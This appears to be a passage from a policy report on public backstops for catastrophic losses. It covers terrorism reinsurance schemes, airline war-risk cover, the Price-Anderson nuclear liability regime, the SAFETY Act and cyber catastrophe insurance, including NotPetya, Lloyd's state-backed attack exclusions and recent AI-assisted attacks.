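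Four other countries also collect money in advance, but they give private insurers very different roles.

| Country | Scheme | How businesses get cover | Who pays before the state | State's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | GAREAT, from 2002 | Property policies must include terrorism | A pool of insurers, then private reinsurers | Unlimited guarantee through CCR, a state-owned reinsurer |
| Germany | Extremus, from 2002 | Separate, optional policies for large properties | Extremus and its reinsurers, up to a few billion euros | Guarantee above the private layer, up to a fixed limit |
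| Australia | Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation, from 2003 | The law overrides terrorism exclusions after an official declaration | Insurers, the public corporation's fund and private reinsurers | Guarantee of A$10 billion |
| Spain | Consorcio de Compensación de Seguros, from the 1940s | A compulsory surcharge on property and other policies pays for it | The Consorcio, a public insurer, from its own reserves | Unlimited guarantee |

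The lack of terrorism data matters less in Spain because the Consorcio covers floods, earthquakes and terrorism from the same reserves. A mistaken estimate of attack frequency therefore affects only part of its business. It paid claims after the Madrid train bombings of 2004, though floods have cost it far more. Because nearly every policyholder pays the surcharge, the Consorcio also avoids adverse selection, but policyholders in safe places subsidise those in dangerous ones, as they do under the American surcharge.

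Australia has used its equivalent of American certification, an official declaration. In January 2015, its government declared the previous month's siege of a Sydney café a terrorist incident, which prevented insurers from relying on terrorism exclusions. The claims were small enough for insurers to pay without the public reinsurer.

### Does free reinsurance displace private capital?

Private reinsurers can't match a price of zero, so critics of the American program argue that it keeps them out of layers they might otherwise cover. Insurers' shares fell as the Act passed in 2002, which fits this view, although other bad news may have caused the fall.

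Reinsurers dispute it. The Reinsurance Association of America told Treasury that its members can risk capital on terrorism because the program limits their exposure to extreme losses. They sell a lot of cover below and alongside the federal layer, and captives alone bought $41.7 billion of terrorism reinsurance limits in 2023. But the reinsurers' statement shows only that the present arrangement suits them, and they have an interest in keeping a program in which the government absorbs the worst losses.

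Congress's own changes are better evidence of how much risk private companies can take on. Between 2003 and 2020 it nearly tripled the deductible rate and raised the trigger from zero to $200 million, while terrorism cover remained widely available and cheap. GAO concluded in *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (2020) that the changes had reduced the government's exposure. Private companies could evidently take on more risk than Congress first required, and they may be able to take on still more. However, no attack since 2001 has tested whether they would keep offering cover after a large loss, which is when reinsurers have withdrawn in the past.

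Terrorism reinsurance has recently grown more slowly than reinsurance for natural disasters, even though the Federal Insurance Office finds that reinsurers are more willing to cover conventional attacks than before. The free federal layer may be reducing demand. Pools abroad have to pay for protection, and they have sought private investors. Pool Re sponsored the first terrorism catastrophe bond, and GAREAT later raised €100 million through another. These bonds show that some investors will take terrorism risk at a price, but they are tiny beside the federal commitment, so they are little guide to how much risk investors would take.

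Chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological attacks pose a problem for the displacement argument. The federal program shares these losses on the same terms, yet most property insurers still exclude them and little private reinsurance is available. An insurer with $1 billion in eligible annual premiums that suffered a $5 billion loss would bear $1.16 billion of it even after the federal payment, more than those premiums. Its 20% share is limited only by the $100 billion program cap. If the federal program were merely displacing private capital, one would expect to see more of that capital here, where federal help is least adequate.

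### Does it make insurers and owners less careful?

The Congressional Budget Office argued in *Federal Reinsurance for Terrorism Risks* (2007) that subsidised cover weakens the incentive to reduce losses. For building owners, the effect is probably small, because terrorism cover is so cheap that even a large discount would pay for little security. At the 2025 average of $27 per $1 million, cover for a $100 million building costs $2,700 a year. If the premium doubled without federal support and the insurer then offered half off for better security, the owner would save $2,700, which might pay for a guard for a few days.

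Discounts would save more for owners of likely targets. A standalone policy for the same building would cost $55,400 at the 2025 average, so a 20% discount would save $11,080. Pool Re has offered small discounts for security improvements, so a public scheme can reward precautions if it sets prices. Whether it should do so depends on the precaution, because some only divert attackers to other targets.

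Moral hazard among insurers is a more serious concern. Once an insurer has passed its deductible, each additional $100 million of damage costs it only $20 million, so it has less reason to avoid concentrating its policies in one district. If it limits its loss from a truck bomb to a fixed share of its capital, federal help lets it sell five times as much cover beyond the deductible. This makes cover easier to find in Manhattan, as Congress intended, but also increases the loss the government would share.

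In *The Effects of Government Intervention on the Market for Corporate Terrorism Insurance*, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2011) looked for this behaviour by comparing how American insurers spread their terrorism cover and their ordinary property cover, which has no free federal reinsurance. They found that the terrorism cover was less diversified. This is consistent with the backstop making insurers less careful about accumulation, but it could also arise because the businesses most eager to buy terrorism cover are in a few large cities. The comparison can't fully separate these explanations, since no group of American insurers sold the same cover without the federal program.

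The deductible limits this moral hazard. A large insurer might have to lose billions of dollars before the government paid anything, and it would want to avoid that loss no matter who paid for losses above the deductible. Captives' deductibles are so small that they do much less to limit moral hazard. But a captive's owner also owns the building at risk, and will care about the deaths and disruption that insurance does not repair.

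### A temporary program in its third decade

Congress expected private insurers to need a few years to recover. With the extension to 2034, the program will have lasted 32 years. The Federal Insurance Office concluded in June 2026 that private insurers still could not absorb terrorism risk and that even a short lapse could seriously disrupt the market. Its evidence included 18 written comments, mostly from insurers, brokers, large policyholders and their trade associations, nearly all of whom benefit from the program.

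Supporters answer that the reasons for the program remain, since large attacks are still rare and time does not reduce accumulation. They argue that an expiry date was the wrong design for a lasting problem, and that repeated deadlines only create uncertainty for people buying insurance or building offices.

The trade association APCIA told Hemenway that the program has operated at "virtually no cost to taxpayers". That has been true so far because no attack has been certified, which is also why insurers have made high profits on terrorism cover. If the government had a 1% chance each year of paying $38 billion that it would not recover, its expected cost would be $380 million a year, even though it would probably go 24 years without paying anything.

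Permanence is also a matter of degree, since the American government has been slowly leaving the market. The insurer in the worked example would have borne 19% of its loss in 2003 and would bear 43% now, mostly because the government has raised deductibles. This works for ordinary bombings because insurers can afford to keep more of the loss. For chemical or nuclear attacks, higher deductibles could lead the few insurers who choose to cover them to stop, and workers' compensation insurers, who cannot exclude them, to leave the business. The broker Aon told Treasury that these insurers would have no way to limit the risk without the program.

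## Public schemes for catastrophic liability: aviation and nuclear power

Terrorism backstops mostly help insurers pay for damaged property and injured workers. Airlines and nuclear operators also face liability to third parties. Damage to a building can't cost its owner more than the building is worth, but one aircraft or reactor can harm thousands of people and do more damage than its operator could pay for. Governments have responded by limiting what these companies owe, though they have not always arranged for someone else to pay the rest.

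### How airlines lost their war cover

Before September 2001, airlines bought liability cover for war and terrorism as an add-on to their ordinary policies. According to the trade publication FlightGlobal, it cost about 2 cents per passenger, or roughly $30 million a year worldwide. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* puts the aviation losses from the September 11 attacks at about $5.6 billion, adjusted for inflation, which equals well over a century of those premiums.

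Marine insurers' right to cancel at short notice helps them stay in dangerous markets, but a similar clause nearly grounded the world's airlines. On September 17, 2001, aviation insurers gave seven days' notice that they would withdraw war-risk cover, and Wastnage reported that most of the major insurers did so simultaneously. They offered to sell back up to $50 million of third-party cover (for people and property outside the aircraft) at $1.25 per passenger. Banks and leasing companies required at least $1 billion, so an airline with only $50 million would have breached its contracts by flying.

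Airlines thought the new price was excessive. Delta's chief risk officer told FlightGlobal that even if airlines had to pay for all the third-party damage of September 11, the cost would be about 35 cents per passenger. Insurers replied that the surcharge also had to pay for future attacks and that aviation claims had exceeded premiums for years.

Most governments agreed within days to cover airlines' losses above $50 million, for $7.50 per departure. On a flight with 100 passengers, that is 7.5 cents per passenger. Insurers had priced a much smaller layer at $1.25 per passenger. A high layer should cost less per dollar of cover because fewer losses reach it, but the governments probably still charged less than a private insurer would have. AIG's private policy provided $1 billion of cover for the equivalent of about $2.25 per passenger.

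### The return of private cover

British Airways, KLM and Virgin Atlantic were among the first airlines to replace state cover with private insurance. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Airline insurance available* describes a policy led by AIG that offered $1 billion per occurrence, twice as much as any other insurer had offered since the September 11 attacks. European governments ended their schemes in late 2002. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Not Pulling Airline Cover* (2003) cites brokers who said that insurers did not withdraw cover when the Iraq war began in March 2003.

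American airlines stayed with the government for another decade. In November 2002 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to cover aircraft and passengers as well as third parties. The policies had no deductible, and Congress limited the premium to twice what each airline had paid for federal third-party cover that June. By January 2014 the FAA insured 44 airlines, which carried 99% of American passenger traffic measured by distance flown. The agency collected about $163 million in premiums a year, so it would have needed 34 years of premiums to pay for a loss like that of 2001.

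The FAA paid only about $10 million in claims between 2001 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service. Nearly all of that came from one incident in 2012, when an airline employee seized an empty SkyWest jet and taxied it into a terminal building.

The airlines' trade association had warned that ending the program could cost its members hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet 17 airlines cancelled their federal policies between April and August 2014 because private cover had become cheaper and more plentiful. The 27 that kept theirs accounted for about 4% of traffic. Congress let the program expire that December.

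Aviation provides better evidence than the terrorism backstop does that cheap public cover displaces private insurance, because European airlines offer a comparison. They bought private cover for more than a decade while their American competitors mostly bought from the FAA. The comparison isn't perfect, since insurers might have charged American airlines more because they were likelier targets, but private insurers were clearly willing to cover large airlines long before 2014.

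The government still keeps a much smaller program in reserve. Under a 2022 addition to the U.S. Code's *Transportation* title, the FAA may insure an airline for up to 90 days if its insurer cancels its war liability cover. The airline pays the same rate as before, even though the insurer presumably cancelled because it thought the danger had grown. That is generous to airlines, but the 90-day limit lets private insurers set new prices without competing against the government for years. The FAA's authority to offer this cover is permanent, so airlines don't face the repeated expiry dates that trouble buyers of terrorism insurance.

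### Limiting what the airlines owed

The *Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act* (2001), which became law 11 days after the attacks, dealt with the claims that airlines already faced. It limited each airline's liability for the September 11 crashes to the amount of its liability insurance. If an airline had $1.5 billion of cover and courts found it owed $4 billion, claimants would share the $1.5 billion. All lawsuits over the crashes had to go to one federal court in New York.

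For later attacks, Congress let the Transportation Secretary certify that an airline was a victim of terrorism and limit its liability to third parties to $100 million. The government would take responsibility for anything above that. In the same example, third parties could collect $100 million from the airline and $3.9 billion from the government. The provision originally lasted 180 days, but Congress repeatedly extended it, and it covered attacks until December 2014.

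The Act also gave airlines up to $5 billion in cash and $10 billion in loan guarantees. An airline that wanted a guarantee had to restrict the pay of its highest earners for two years, and the government could ask for a share in its future profits. Congress attached no such conditions to the liability limit.

### The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund

A limit on liability protects the airline at the victims' expense unless someone else compensates them. The Act therefore created a federal fund for people injured in the attacks and the families of those killed. Claimants didn't have to prove that anyone was negligent, but they gave up the right to sue the airlines. The fund's administrator, the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, had 120 days to decide each claim. Taxpayers paid for the fund, and there was no limit on the total it could pay out.

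*Final Report of the Special Master* (Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, 2004) records payments of $7.049 billion for 2,880 deaths and 2,680 injuries. The average award was more than $2 million for a death and nearly $400,000 for an injury. About 97% of the families of those killed took part. Feinberg and colleagues attribute this partly to the delay and uncertainty of lawsuits, and partly to staff who contacted families and told them roughly what they would receive. The liability limit probably also encouraged families to take part, since those who sued would have had to compete with the owners of destroyed buildings for the same insurance money.

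The size of each award depended on the victim's lost income, so a banker's family usually qualified for more than a firefighter's. Because the fund also deducted life insurance and pensions, families who had insured themselves received less from it. Feinberg acknowledged that equal payments might have caused less controversy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sept. 11 Victims Fund Is Declared an Overall Success* (2004).

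The fund closed in 2003, before many rescue workers and residents knew that they were ill. Congress reopened it in 2011 and later extended the deadline for claims to 2090, according to Szymendera's *The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF)* (2024). The reopened fund has awarded more than $16.8 billion to over 71,000 people, and new claims rose from about 700 a month in 2024 to 900 in 2025, according to its *VCF 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The later awards are already more than twice the original $7 billion. An insurer that had promised to pay for all injuries from the attacks would still be receiving claims 25 years later.

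### How Price-Anderson pays for a nuclear accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when the United States had almost no commercial reactors. Lawmakers wanted to make sure money would be available for victims, and to stop fear of huge claims from keeping private companies out of nuclear power (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021, *The Price-Anderson Act*).

Each large reactor site must have $500 million of private liability insurance. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, provides it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. At that rate, the premiums from such a site would pay for one full $500 million loss about every 450 years, before expenses.

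If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, operators pay an equal share of the excess for each reactor in the scheme, up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors, this second layer comes to about $15 billion. If a court finds that claims may exceed both layers, operators can be charged up to 5% more, or about $7.9 million per reactor. The table shows who would pay at different levels of damage, leaving out legal costs.

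| Damage to the public | Private insurers pay | Each reactor pays | Damage above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 |
| $5 billion | $500 million | $47 million | $0 |
| $15 billion | $500 million | $153 million | $0 |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $166 million | About $34 billion |

The second layer needs no fund in advance, like the surcharge behind the American terrorism backstop, but only reactor owners pay for it. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants.

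The money would arrive slowly because the statute, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, limits what each reactor pays in any one year. The limit is about $25 million after adjustment for inflation, so the whole industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year and need more than six years to provide the full $15 billion. The NRC can ask Congress for an advance or, with Congress's approval, borrow from the Treasury. The reactor owners then repay the money with interest.

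A severe accident could also weaken the companies that have to pay. Japan shut down all its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. If American regulators did the same, owners would owe assessments while their plants earned nothing. The NRC can guarantee payments that owners fail to make and take a claim on their plants in return, so taxpayers could end up covering some defaults. The layer also shrinks by $158 million whenever a reactor leaves the scheme.

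### Who is liable for a nuclear accident

Several companies could share the blame for an accident, including the reactor's designer, its builder and the makers of its pumps and valves. Under American law, victims can sue any of them, but the operator's insurance and the industry assessments pay for whoever is found liable. This is called economic channelling. Most other countries with nuclear power use legal channelling, which makes the operator the only company that victims can sue.

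Channelling means that suppliers don't each have to insure against the same accident. It also makes an insurer's total exposure to a single accident easier to measure. The NRC notes that all other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so an insurer can limit its exposure through its share of the pool. The September 11 attacks, by contrast, led to claims on many kinds of policy. The disadvantage of channelling is that a careless supplier has less to fear from a lawsuit.

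In the most serious accidents, which the law calls extraordinary nuclear occurrences, the NRC can also require operators and their insurers to give up several defences. They can't argue that nobody was at fault, or that a claim is too old if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury. Victims still have to show that the accident caused the harm, which is difficult for cancers that also have other causes. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar combination of strict, limited and exclusive liability for frontier AI developers.

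### What happens above the two layers

Price-Anderson limits total liability for an accident at a large reactor to the two private layers plus the surcharge, or about $16.3 billion. The government has not promised to pay anything above that. Congress has committed to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary to provide "full and prompt compensation". Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the limit, the President must send Congress an estimate of the excess damage and at least one plan for paying for it. Congress could use taxpayers' money or impose a new charge on the nuclear industry, but it could also reject the plan.

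Under the original Act, the government promised up to $500 million above private insurance, which at first was limited to $60 million. As required private protection rises above $60 million, the federal part falls by the same amount, reaching zero at $560 million. Required private protection for large reactors passed that level decades ago. Federal indemnities remain for smaller reactors, universities and Energy Department contractors. The contractors' indemnity is by far the largest, at $10 billion before adjustment for inflation.

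*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) cites the Price-Anderson Act as one precedent for a scheme that combines private insurance, an industry pool and federal reinsurance for the worst losses. The Act is a good precedent for the first two layers but not for the third, at least for commercial power reactors. The terrorism program is a closer match for the third layer because it commits federal money in advance.

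The law also provides that once a court finds claims may exceed the limit, payments can't pass 15% of it, or about $2.4 billion, without the court's approval. The court can then set money aside for illnesses that appear years later. Experience with the September 11 fund suggests that this is wise, because early claimants could otherwise use up money needed by people who fall ill later.

### Three Mile Island and the size of the subsidy

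The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 is the largest test of the scheme. Insurers had $140 million available. They gave evacuated families money for living expenses, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. The NRC puts the total at about $71 million, including litigation costs. The last lawsuits ended in 2003, 24 years after the accident.

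The claims stayed within the first layer, so other reactor owners paid nothing. The accident showed that insurers could pay small claims quickly, but it did not test the assessments or the liability limit. The NRC also decided that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", so the operator kept its legal defences.

Cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion, far more than the public's claims. Price-Anderson doesn't cover an operator's own losses. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of separate insurance at each site to pay for stabilising and decontaminating a reactor after an accident.

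Compensation for Fukushima has passed ¥10 trillion, or more than $60 billion, several times the American limit. Japanese law did not limit the operator's liability, but the company could not pay such a sum on its own, so the state had to provide financing. Unlimited liability does little for victims if the company is judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay what it owes.

Critics regard the American limit as a subsidy because operators don't pay to insure the damage above it. Estimates of its value vary widely. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at about $22 million a year per reactor under the rules then in force. In 1998 Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated it at about $600,000 and called any such figure highly speculative.

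The estimates vary so much because they depend on the chance of a very rare accident. Suppose the worst accident would cause $100 billion of damage, leaving about $84 billion above the limit. If each reactor has a one-in-a-million chance of such an accident each year, the expected loss above the limit is $84,000 per reactor per year. At one in 100,000 it is $840,000, and at one in 10,000 it is $8.4 million. Decades of operation by about 100 American reactors are too few to reliably distinguish the first two rates. An insurer would also add a large risk load, so operators probably save more than the expected loss.

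The assessments are another possible subsidy besides the limit, since an operator that causes a $15 billion accident pays only a small share of them. The other owners bear most of that cost, so it is a transfer within the industry rather than a cost to the public.

### The SAFETY Act

In 2002 Congress also passed the SAFETY Act, which limits liability for companies that sell anti-terrorism products. A company that makes bomb detectors might earn a few thousand dollars from each one, but face enormous claims if a detector missed a bomb. Before an attack happens, the company can apply to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for this protection.

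The DHS page *Approved Technologies* describes two levels of protection. For the first, called Designation, DHS reviews whether the product is useful and decides how much liability insurance the seller must carry. If terrorists strike and the product fails, the seller's liability can't exceed that amount, and courts can't award punitive damages. The second level, Certification, requires a stricter review of safety and performance, and gives the seller a further defence that can defeat a product liability claim altogether.

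Suppose DHS requires $20 million of insurance for a detector, and the detector misses an attack that causes $300 million of harm. Victims could recover at most $20 million from the seller, and possibly nothing if DHS had certified the detector. No public fund would cover the rest, and victims couldn't recover it by suing the building's operator for relying on a faulty detector, because the law allows such claims only against the seller.

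DHS had approved more than 1,000 technologies after about 15 years, according to HSToday. Approvals expire, so sellers have to apply again. An approval from September 2026, for a Northrop Grumman system that screens mailrooms for anthrax, lasts until the end of 2033. We can infer from the number of approvals that companies value the protection, but not how many of the products would have gone unsold without it.

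Courts have had little chance to interpret the Act. After a gunman killed 58 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the casino company MGM argued that the Act barred claims against it because DHS had certified its security contractor's services. MGM settled for up to $800 million before a court ruled on that argument.

### What governments received for limiting liability

The table separates the two limits for airlines because Congress provided for the excess in only one of them.

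| Protection | Who is liable | Limit on liability | Who pays above the limit | What the state requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines, September 11 crashes | The airline, if at fault | Its liability insurance | Nobody automatically, though a public fund compensates for deaths and injuries | No safety conditions |
| Airlines, later attacks until 2014 | The airline, if at fault | $100 million to third parties, if certified | The federal government | No safety conditions |
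| Large nuclear reactors | Any responsible company, with the operator's cover paying | About $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically, though Congress must consider relief | A licence, private insurance and shared assessments |
| SAFETY Act products | The seller | Insurance set by DHS | Nobody | Product review and insurance |

Timing seems to explain much of the difference in what governments required. Nuclear companies and sellers of security products wanted protection before they would invest, so the government could ask for insurance and inspections first. In September 2001, the airlines were already flying, millions of people depended on them, and their insurance was about to end. The government had only days to act and could hardly threaten to let every airline stop flying. It could have set terms for an emergency scheme years earlier, when airlines were paying 2 cents per passenger for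 insurance and few people thought such a scheme was needed.

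## What cyber catastrophe insurance shows about digital risk

Cyber insurance is probably the closest existing test of how insurers would handle frontier AI, because the two risks share several features. Nuclear insurers know where every reactor is and aviation insurers can count the aircraft they cover, but losses from a computer attack or failure can spread across continents within hours because so many companies run the same software. Attackers adapt to new defences, as terrorists do, and their methods can change before insurers have collected much loss data. Many policyholders also depend on the same few suppliers of cloud computing, email and operating systems.

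### Silent cover in old policies

Many older policies covered cyberattacks without naming them, as they had covered terrorism before September 2001. If a hacker makes a furnace overheat and a factory burns down, the fire insurer may have to pay even though the policy never mentions computers.

In 2017 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises insurers' finances in Britain, told insurers to identify and manage the cyber risk in all their policies, including this silent cover. Insurers had to review the policy wording in each line of business and estimate what an attack would cost them. In 2019 Lloyd's of London went further and told its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in January 2020.

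An insurer could then exclude the risk or cover it openly and charge for it. Some did a little of both. One standard property clause excludes cyber losses but still covers a fire that follows an accidental computer failure. It doesn't cover the same fire if a hacker causes it. A factory owner can buy a separate cyber policy, but many of those exclude physical damage, so removing silent cover can leave the owner uninsured for such a fire.

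*Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) reports that silent cyber exposure is gradually returning to property and casualty policies, and that insurers are also searching old policies for silent AI cover.

### NotPetya and Merck's claim

On June 27, 2017, attackers spread malicious software called NotPetya through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but victims had no practical way to recover their data. Western governments blamed Russia and said it had meant to destabilise Ukraine. The software spread to thousands of companies worldwide, according to Claims Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion. Property Claim Services, which compiles industry loss estimates, put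 insured losses at more than $3 billion, about 90% of them under policies not sold as cyber cover.

The American drugmaker Merck said it had lost about $1.4 billion and claimed on its property insurance. Its policies excluded "hostile or warlike" action by a government, in peace or war, and its insurers argued that a Russian military operation was hostile. Merck sued more than 30 of them in 2018. Its law firm, Covington (2023), says the policies expressly covered cyber losses, so the dispute was mainly about an old exclusion that nobody had rewritten for computer attacks, rather than about silent cover.

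Merck won at trial and on appeal. The trial court held that the exclusion applied only to physical warfare between armed forces, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2024). In May 2023 an appeals court agreed that the exclusion required military action. *N.J. Appeals Court Rules War Exclusion Doesn't Apply to NotPetya Attack* (Sams, 2023) reports that eight insurers were still contesting about $699 million by then. The judges wrote that the insurers' reading would have "stretched the meaning of 'hostile' to its outer limit". New Jersey's Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but the parties settled in January 2024 on confidential terms.

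The dispute had lasted six and a half years, longer than the one over the World Trade Center. The rulings bind only courts in New Jersey, and the snack maker Mondelez settled a similar case in Illinois during the trial, so no American court of last resort has decided how the old war exclusion applies to cyberattacks. Within weeks of September 11, insurers had announced that they would not use their war exclusions. They did try to use them after NotPetya, but the wording had been written with armies and navies in mind and did not protect them.

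### The Lloyd's rules on state-backed attacks

In August 2022 Lloyd's told its insurers to rewrite the exclusion so that, from March 2023, every standalone cyber policy would exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function. Lloyd's was worried about accumulation. Its chief underwriting officer explained in a later bulletin, *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024), that states may attack in order to disrupt other states, so they may design their attacks to cause failures across a whole system.

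Insurers responded with many different clauses, which Lloyd's sorted into types. The last column of the table applies the five main types to an American company that suffers losses when a Russian attack cripples Ukraine.

| Type | What the clause excludes | Is the American company covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All state-backed attacks | No |
| 2 | State-backed attacks in a war, and all losses from others that significantly impair a state | No |
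| 3 | As type 2, except peacetime losses outside the impaired state | Yes, unless the attack is part of a war |
| 4 | As type 3, except wartime losses outside the warring states | Yes |
| 5 | As type 2 or 3, but an attack counts as impairing a state only if it damages infrastructure broadly and a state responds with force | Depends on whether there is a war and how states respond |

Lloyd's has banned type 4 since January 2025, but an insurer may still sell the wartime cover as a clear and separate product. Lloyd's also banned policies with no suitable clause. DAC Beachcroft's *State-backed cyber-attack exclusions* (2024) reports that some Lloyd's insurers complained that the rules made them uncompetitive because rivals outside Lloyd's did not have to follow them.

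The new clauses are clearer than those in Merck's policies, but they would not have automatically settled its case. Under type 3, Merck's cover would have depended on whether NotPetya was part of a war. Fighting in eastern Ukraine had begun in 2014, but Russia denied taking part. A large company also buys its cover in layers from several insurers, so some layers could cover an attack that others exclude.

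### Why attribution is so difficult

An insurer that relies on one of these clauses has to show that a state was behind the attack. Investigators can often trace an attack to particular computers or recognise a group's tools, but attackers rent servers in other countries and copy each other's code, so this evidence can mislead. Even identifying the attackers correctly may not be enough, because a criminal gang might work for a government one month and for itself the next, or a government might merely tolerate it.

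Governments have better intelligence than insurers, but they may not want to reveal it or accuse another state. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, more than seven months after the attack, but policyholders need money for repairs in the first weeks. If no government attributes an attack, the insurer bears the burden of proof, according to the law firm Mallesons in *Lloyd’s of London announces cyber-attack insurance exclusions for “state backed cyber-attack”*.

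This makes the war exclusion a poor tool for controlling accumulation. An insurer that sets a $100,000 sub-limit for losses from shared software can calculate the most it could owe once it knows how many policyholders were affected. If it relies on a war exclusion instead, its probable maximum loss depends on evidence it may never obtain, so it may have to hold capital as if the exclusion will fail.

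### How the models replace location

Cyber modellers group policyholders by the suppliers they share instead of by location. They collect what they can about a company's cloud provider, email service and operating system, partly by scanning its systems over the internet, and fill the gaps with what is typical for its industry and size. An event in the model is a failure or attack at one supplier, and its "footprint" is the list of companies that depend on that supplier.

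The model also has to include how long the outage lasts, because cyber policies usually have a waiting period before they pay for lost income. Suppose 600 of an insurer's policyholders use one cloud provider, each loses $10,000 per hour of downtime, and their policies have a 10-hour waiting period. A 12-hour outage would cost the insurer $12 million, since it pays for only two hours. A 48-hour outage, four times as long, would cost $228 million, 19 times as much. A small error in estimating how quickly engineers can restore the service therefore has a large effect on the estimated loss.

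This helps explain why recent failures have cost insurers less than they feared. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers. No attacker was involved. The Federal Insurance Office cites a loss estimate of $1.5 billion and calls the incident a near miss. Many companies restored their systems within a day or so.

### Treasury's three model runs

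The Federal Insurance Office ran a commercial cyber model on artificial portfolios that it built from insurers' anonymised data. It tested three attacks, each with 10,000 simulations:

- Attackers break into a leading email service and encrypt the data of selected customers for ransom.
- Attackers break into a certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and systems, and revoke huge numbers of certificates. Browsers stop trusting thousands of websites, and companies' systems stop trusting each other.
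- A ransomware worm spreads by itself through a flaw in a widely used operating system.

The table gives the insured losses. A one-in-100-year loss is one that insurers have a 1% chance of exceeding in any year.

| | Email provider | Certificate authority | Operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers in the portfolio | 23 small | 13 larger | 61 of all sizes |
| Yearly cyber premiums | $338 million | $2.66 billion | $4.17 billion |
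| Average yearly loss | $20.5 million | $117.8 million | $238.9 million |
| One-in-20-year loss | $51.6 million | $0 | $0 |
| One-in-50-year loss | Over $200 million | $1.6 billion | $0 |
| One-in-100-year loss | Not stated here | Not stated here | $3.29 billion |
| One-in-1,000-year loss | Over $1.7 billion | $13.9 billion | $49.21 billion |

The three portfolios differ, so the columns can't be compared to find which attack is worst. The operating system results show why cyber catastrophes are hard to insure. The average yearly loss is less than 6% of premiums, which insurers could easily afford, but the one-in-1,000-year loss equals almost 12 years of premiums. Because the model produces no loss in most years, an insurer could collect premiums for decades without learning whether it had charged enough.

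Running more simulations would not improve the assumptions behind them. The $49 billion loss is 2.7% of the $1.84 trillion of cover in the portfolio. If a worm used up 10% of that cover, insurers would owe $184 billion. Modellers have few real events to check such figures against. The closest match is WannaCry, a worm that infected about 300,000 computers in 2017 and caused an estimated $4 billion of economic losses, of which insurers paid about $60 million. The simulations also leave out exclusions and reinsurance. If a war exclusion applied, insurers would pay less and their customers would bear the difference.

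### Premiums, reinsurance and bonds

Cyber insurance is still a small business. Global premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). The modelled worm would cost American insurers about three times that amount. Ordinary losses are much steadier. American insurers reimbursed $142 million of ransom payments in 2023, $198 million in 2024 and $139 million in 2025.

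Insurers passed on about 44% of their cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2024, according to Jain (2025) in *Pressures for cyber re/insurers in mature markets*. Reinsurers could pay a much smaller share of a very large loss, because many cap their losses under quota shares at 300% of the premium they receive. If the insurers in the operating system run had passed on 44% of their premiums through quota shares with this cap, reinsurers would pay about $5.5 billion of the $49 billion loss, and insurers would pay the other $44 billion. Insurers can also buy excess-of-loss cover, and S&P Global Ratings' *Soft Market, Hard Reality* finds that reinsurers are offering more of it. But reinsurers pass on little cyber risk themselves, so they keep much of the risk they take on.

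Catastrophe bonds have added little cyber coverage. Sponsors issued the first cyber bonds in 2023, and by July 2026 these made up 1.3% of the catastrophe bond market, or roughly $850 million. The only new one in the first half of 2026 was a $35 million bond that pays the reinsurer Hannover Re if a major cloud service fails for long enough. Because the payment depends on the outage and not on claims, investors don't have to leave their money in trust for years during legal disputes over claims. But Hannover Re takes the risk that the payment won't match its losses.

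S&P attributes the shortage of new bonds mainly to cheap reinsurance, which gives insurers little reason to issue them. Investors are also cautious about the most extreme losses. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but a computer worm that stopped half the economy would probably hurt their other holdings too.

### AI-assisted attacks and the price of cover

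Attackers' use of AI agents rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) reports on a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms, many of which estimated that breaches rose by between 30% and 100% in October. Sygnia, an Israeli company that helps victims recover from attacks, turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June.

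That shortage of help also creates accumulation. Two companies that suffer unrelated attacks in the same week may need the same experts, and the one that has to wait will be offline longer and make a larger claim. Similarly, builders are scarce after hurricanes, so repairs cost more.

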